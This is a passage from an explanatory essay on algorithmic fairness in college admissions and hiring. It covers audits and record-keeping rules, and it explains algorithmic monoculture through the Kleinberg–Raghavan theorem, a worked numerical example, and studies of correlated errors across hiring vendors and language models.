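A rule that doesn't use group membership predicts the same grade for everyone rated 8, the average of 3.3. If the college has 100 places and breaks ties by lot, it will admit about 75 students from group A and 25 from group B, with average grades of 3.45. A rule that uses group membership can account for the fact that an 8 predicts higher grades in group B. With no fairness requirement, only the aim of predicting grades accurately, it admits the 50 strong students from each group, and the average rises to 3.6.

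The correction works only if the outcome is recorded accurately. Suppose professors also underrate group B by 0.6 points. Its strong students would then have recorded grades of 3.0, the same as the weaker students in group A. Both rules would predict 3.0 for group B's strong students, so using group membership would not correct the error.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, concludes that a preference for fairness can change how one uses a prediction, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but should not change how one makes it. They tested this on national data about 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended four-year colleges. In the simulation, a college admits half of them and can choose how many black students to take from the top of a separate list. If the college allows 14 percent of those admitted to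 have a grade average below 2.75, the class can be 7 percent black when the algorithm ignores race and 19 percent black when it uses race. Going by the headcounts, a class that is 19 percent black would include nearly all the black students in the data, so the figure is not a forecast for a real college. But the comparison shows that ignoring race made the algorithm rank black students less accurately, because high school results predicted college grades differently for the two groups.

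A rule that uses race raises a legal problem because it treats people differently by race, even if it does so to undo a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with this, but thought they might be wrong to be. When they wrote, colleges could still consider race for the sake of diversity. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which makes a race-aware admissions algorithm even harder to defend.

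### How much a regulator needs to see

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) modeled the case for disclosure mathematically in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. A regulator oversees many firms, some of which value good work less when it comes from a disadvantaged group. She can't dictate whom they hire, but she can ban them from using certain characteristics. Without algorithms, she doesn't know which characteristics predict performance. Some discrimination survives because allowing more characteristics gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out the group, while allowing fewer makes unprejudiced firms' predictions less accurate.

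Now suppose the firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein also proposed this kind of "algorithmic audit" in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020). With this information, the regulator can see which characteristics predict performance, allow those and ban the rest, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule, nothing improves, because the regulator can't tell whether a firm uses a characteristic to predict performance or to keep people out.

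The result of zero depends on two strong assumptions, that the audit reveals exactly what predicts performance and that everyone agrees on what good performance is. Rambachan and colleagues also have the regulator ban the use of group membership, which seems to contradict the example of the letters. The cases differ because, in their model of regulation, they assume that the relevant characteristics mean the same thing in both groups, which isn't true of biased letters.

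A less complete audit may still be useful if it has a clear target. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) used consumer lending data to compare simple models that anyone could read with complex models regulated using explanation tools suited to the context. It found that the complex models were better for both lender and regulator.

### Records and the law

The argument depends on firms keeping their training data, objectives and models, and letting others examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Search engines and online advertising systems retrain so often that they may not store enough to reconstruct a past decision. Companies that sell algorithms to government agencies prefer to keep the details secret. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose new record-keeping duties. They concede that these could be expensive,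 but note that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

Some newer rules require part of what the paper proposes. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it requires technical documentation and automatic logs, and it gives regulators access to training data. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

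But in April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such claims under the Civil Rights Act. They now have less help from the government, however, and those who can't afford a lawsuit can make little use of good evidence.

### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) doubts that this kind of scrutiny is focused on the right thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people, which depends on the organization that uses it. In Kentucky, for example, the racial gap came from differences in how judges responded to the tool, and examining the scores alone would not have revealed this.

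He also thinks the focus on discrimination leads people to overlook other failures. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. Such a tool could treat all races equally and still be worthless. In the Netherlands, an automated system accused people of welfare fraud, often because of flawed data, and gave them no chance to appeal.

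Kleinberg and his co-authors could answer that they claim only that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. Narayanan himself says that bias is easier to measure in a centralized automated system than in a traditional one. With the records they want, anyone could also test a hiring tool's predictions on new cases and find out if it doesn't work. And if an organization logs each time its staff override the algorithm, outsiders can study the effects of the people as well as the software. This is a good reply about Kentucky and the hiring tools, but it doesn't help someone who needs a way to appeal, and it doesn't answer those who think the state shouldn't jail people for crimes they might commit.

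Narayanan's other criticism is harder to answer. He says that a trainer needs a definite goal from the start, whereas officials usually discover what they value by comparing actual policies. Kleinberg's remarks to Horwich suggest a partial reply. Asked about using algorithms to target stimulus payments, he said that no algorithm can determine what the payments are for, which is a decision for the democratic process. He sees the use of a model as a dialogue in which people propose a goal, the model estimates the consequences, and people may then revise the goal. This is close to how Narayanan says officials already work, but it requires an institution willing to reconsider its goal after seeing the results. A company that buys hiring software to save money may have little reason to reconsider.

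## Can a more accurate algorithm lead to worse decisions when everyone uses it?

An audit usually examines one employer's tool, but many employers buy their tools from the same few vendors. By May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest if every field has the same crop.

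One older worry about monoculture is that everyone fails together when conditions change. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made this point about lenders, whose similar methods of judging credit all broke down in the financial crisis. The other is that the same people are rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

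Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that, even apart from both worries, a more accurate algorithm can fail to improve the average decision in normal times when everyone uses it.

### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can use a ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm. The two human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available in its own. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

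If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. A human evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. The theorem requires two conditions that make this independent opinion valuable. In these conditions, π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that a ranking π places first and second, and E is an average over the random errors.

The first condition is a *preference for the first position*. Take two independent rankings π and σ of equal accuracy. When they disagree about the top candidate, π's first choice must still be better on average than its second:

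E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

This isn't obvious, because a disagreement means that at least one ranking contains a mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favorite, the committee can take its second choice or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch. If the condition holds, it should meet again.

The second condition is a *preference for weaker competition*. A firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Let π and τ be independent human rankings and σ a more accurate one. Then

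E[top of π without σ's first choice] < E[top of π without τ's first choice].

The theorem is that if both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet social welfare would be higher if both firms used humans.

### The proof

Let *F*(A) and *F*(H) be the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or a human. Let *S*(H after A) be the expected value of the second firm's hire when it uses a human and the first firm used the algorithm, and so on for the other combinations. Each firm goes first half the time, so it compares its options by adding *F* and *S* for each.

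If the rival uses a human, the algorithm is the better choice, because a more accurate ranking has a better top candidate even after the rival has independently removed someone from the pool.

Now suppose the rival uses the algorithm, and begin with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human. If the firm goes first, it does equally well with either. If it goes second, it gets σ₂ with the algorithm. With a human, it gets π₂ when the two rankings have the same top candidate and π₁ when they have different ones. In both cases, π₂ and σ₂ are equally good on average, so the choice makes no difference when the top candidates are the same. When they differ, the firm does better with a human, because it gets π₁, which is better by the first condition. The firm therefore prefers a human.

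If the algorithm were almost perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. The expected values change smoothly with accuracy, so there must be a point in between where the firm is indifferent:

*F*(A) + *S*(A after A) = *F*(H) + *S*(H after A).

The left side is social welfare when both firms use the algorithm. By the second condition, the right side is less than *F*(H) + *S*(H after H), which is social welfare when both use humans. So at the point of indifference, social welfare is lower with the algorithm than with humans. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to prefer it, but social welfare is still lower than if both used humans.

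This is a version of Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described for road traffic in 1968. A new road can make every driver's journey slower, because each driver has a reason to take it and together they congest it. The algorithm in the hiring model is like the new road, in that both firms would gain if it didn't exist, but neither gains by giving it up alone.

### A worked example

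The figures below are calculated from the model for three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, called the accuracy. Human evaluators have an accuracy of 2. They produce the correct ranking with probability 8/21, each of the two rankings with one misordered pair with probability 4/21, each of the two rankings with two misordered pairs with probability 2/21, and the complete reversal with probability 1/21. They therefore put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. The algorithm, with an accuracy of 2.2, does so 60 percent of the time.

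| Firm uses | Rival uses | Value if hiring first | Value if hiring second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.429 | 1.054 | 1.241 |
| Algorithm | Human | 1.478 | 1.085 | 1.282 |
| Human | Algorithm | 1.429 | 1.026 | 1.227 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.478 | 1.000 | 1.239 |

The 1.054 in the first row, for instance, is the second firm's average result over the three candidates its rival might have hired. The rival has hired the best candidate with probability 4/7, and the second firm can then expect 2/3. The rival has hired the middle one with probability 2/7, which raises the expected value to 32/21, and the worst with probability 1/7, which raises it to 5/3.

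If its rival uses a human, a firm raises its average from 1.241 to 1.282 by switching to the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises the firm's average from 1.227 to 1.239. Both firms therefore use the algorithm and average 1.239 each, although they would average 1.241 if both used humans. When both switch, the firm that hires first gains 0.049 and the firm that hires second loses 0.054.

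The total is highest, at 2.509, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human. That arrangement doesn't last, because the firm using the human does better by switching to the algorithm.

With these candidates and evaluators, the paradox occurs only in a narrow range, when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. If its accuracy is 3, each firm can expect 1.308, clearly more than with humans.

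### How much can monoculture cost?

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the Mallows model meets both conditions for any set of candidates. The conditions also hold for three candidates if evaluators see each one's true value plus an error from a normal or a Laplace distribution. The effect disappears in the Plackett-Luce model, where an evaluator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next candidate at random, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first candidate has been hired, the next name on the shared ranking is just as good as the top name on a fresh one, so monoculture makes no difference. With Laplace errors and 15 candidates, the effect can reverse, so that a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

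The losses in the paper are often small. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, social welfare is about 4 percent lower when both firms use the algorithm. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could be hard to notice, since no crisis would draw attention to it. They can also construct cases in which social welfare is negative, by including candidates whose work is worth less than their wages.

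They left open how bad the loss can get in general. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Robert Kleinberg (also at Cornell), Sinanaj and Tardos proved that the best achievable social welfare is at most twice the welfare that results when each firm pursues its own interest. This ratio, called the price of anarchy, is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings.

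The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. Some of the people hired in the best arrangement are actually hired earlier by other firms, so their value isn't lost. The others are still available when the firm that would have hired them takes its turn. That firm could have used its method from the best arrangement and done at least as well on average as it would have there, so its actual choice must be worth at least as much to it. One of these two groups accounts for at least half of the best total, so the firms' actual choices achieve at least half of that total on average.

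A factor of 2 still allows half the value to be lost, and Robert Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that comes arbitrarily close to that loss. Their result assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which excludes the worst cases in the 2021 paper. It also assumes that the rankings are "stochastically consistent", meaning that if two candidates occupy two given places in a ranking, the right order is at least as likely as the wrong one. Normally distributed errors and the Mallows model satisfy this second assumption, but a tool that systematically ranks better women below worse men does not. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

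The model also assumes that firms follow a ranking mechanically. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), social welfare can improve greatly if firms that share a ranking anticipate the competition for its top candidates and choose accordingly.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, studies larger markets, in which many firms make offers and applicants choose the ones they prefer. If each firm has its own algorithm, an applicant gets a job when their highest score is good enough. As the number of firms grows, only the best applicants are hired, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, all firms share one algorithm, and its mistakes persist however many firms there are. But applicants who succeed get offers from every firm and can take the job they like most. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of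 people who can send more applications. The same number of people go without a job in both cases, because the number of jobs doesn't change.

### Rejection by every employer

Hedden and Raghavan develop this last point, which is the main reply to the worry that monoculture shuts people out. They note that if firms hire in turn from one shared ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second, so one rejection does not imply another. Monoculture changes who goes without a job, but not necessarily how many people do. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper, and he and Hedden now conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think.

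Many hiring algorithms, however, screen out applicants below a cut-off before any human looks at them, instead of ranking everyone until the jobs are filled. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure for this situation that divides the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If two employers each reject 20 percent of applicants, independent decisions would leave 4 percent rejected by both. If 12 percent are actually rejected by both, the measure is 3. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, algorithms trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Adapting the same large pretrained model for different tasks had mixed effects, depending on the method of adaptation.

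The 2026 study of hiring applied this idea to real applicants. Its data come from pymetrics, a vendor that scores people on how they play online games, and cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them, compared with roughly 3 percent if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent.

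Some of this clustering may reflect real differences between applicants, since even independent employers will tend to reject a weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicant quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections clustered no more than chance would predict. But the researchers in that experiment had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality could cause little clustering there. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess clustering comes from the shared vendor.

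The pymetrics data also show how much applying more widely helps. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. If people apply only to jobs connected to their previous choices, they need 25 applications to reduce the chance of universal rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

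### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The theory compares a shared algorithm with evaluators who err independently, but human evaluators' errors overlap. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The more human errors overlap, the less a firm loses by replacing its own evaluator with the shared algorithm. A similar question arises when firms use language models from different companies, whose errors might be independent or might overlap enough to amount to a monoculture.

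*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

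Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In their simulation, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20 percent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

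More recent evidence suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, makes models agree more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models before and after post-training. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and an applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Ten models choosing by coin toss would exclude about 1 percent of applicants, and ten in perfect agreement would exclude about half, since one of the two applicants has to lose.

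Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which explained more of their choices after post-training. But the models also came to share a bias against older applicants. After post-training, they excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Bone and colleagues used short artificial profiles and fairly small open models, so the rates may not carry over to the systems employers buy. Their result still shows that buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent judgments.

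### What would pluralism cost?

Jain, Suriyakumar and Creel (2023) propose in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that no set of algorithms should severely limit people's access to opportunity. They treat each decision point as a possible bottleneck and judge it by how severely it restricts people and how legitimate its reasons are. They would relieve severe bottlenecks first. More vendors would help only if their algorithms really differ. Creel has also suggested that firms add some randomness to their screening.

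The effect of keeping some firms off a shared algorithm depends on how accurate the algorithm is. In the worked example, where it is only slightly better than a human, keeping one firm on a human evaluator raises social welfare from 2.478 to 2.509. If the algorithm has an accuracy of 3, the same policy lowers welfare from 2.615 to 2.579 (1.4 percent), and keeping both firms on human evaluators lowers it by 5 percent. Simulations by Kim and colleagues also suggest that avoiding similar algorithms can make hiring worse. Firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did.

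A single algorithm could also combine the information that separate algorithms use. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan with 1,000 candidates, averaging all the firms' estimates into one shared score produced the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The combined score is the most accurate option but also a complete monoculture, and someone would have to collect every firm's data to build it.

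Pluralism may have an advantage over time that these comparisons leave out. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best never learns about the people it passes over, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated a repeated choice between two options of unknown quality. Taken together, groups that learned separately identified the better option more often than one group that shared all its information. Firms that choose separately try different people by accident, and so may learn things that a shared algorithm never would.

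Firms may not choose pluralism even when it doesn't reduce their combined payoff. In the worked example, the firm that keeps its human evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm gets a payoff of 1.227 but could get 1.239 by switching to the algorithm, so someone would have to require or pay it to keep the human evaluator.
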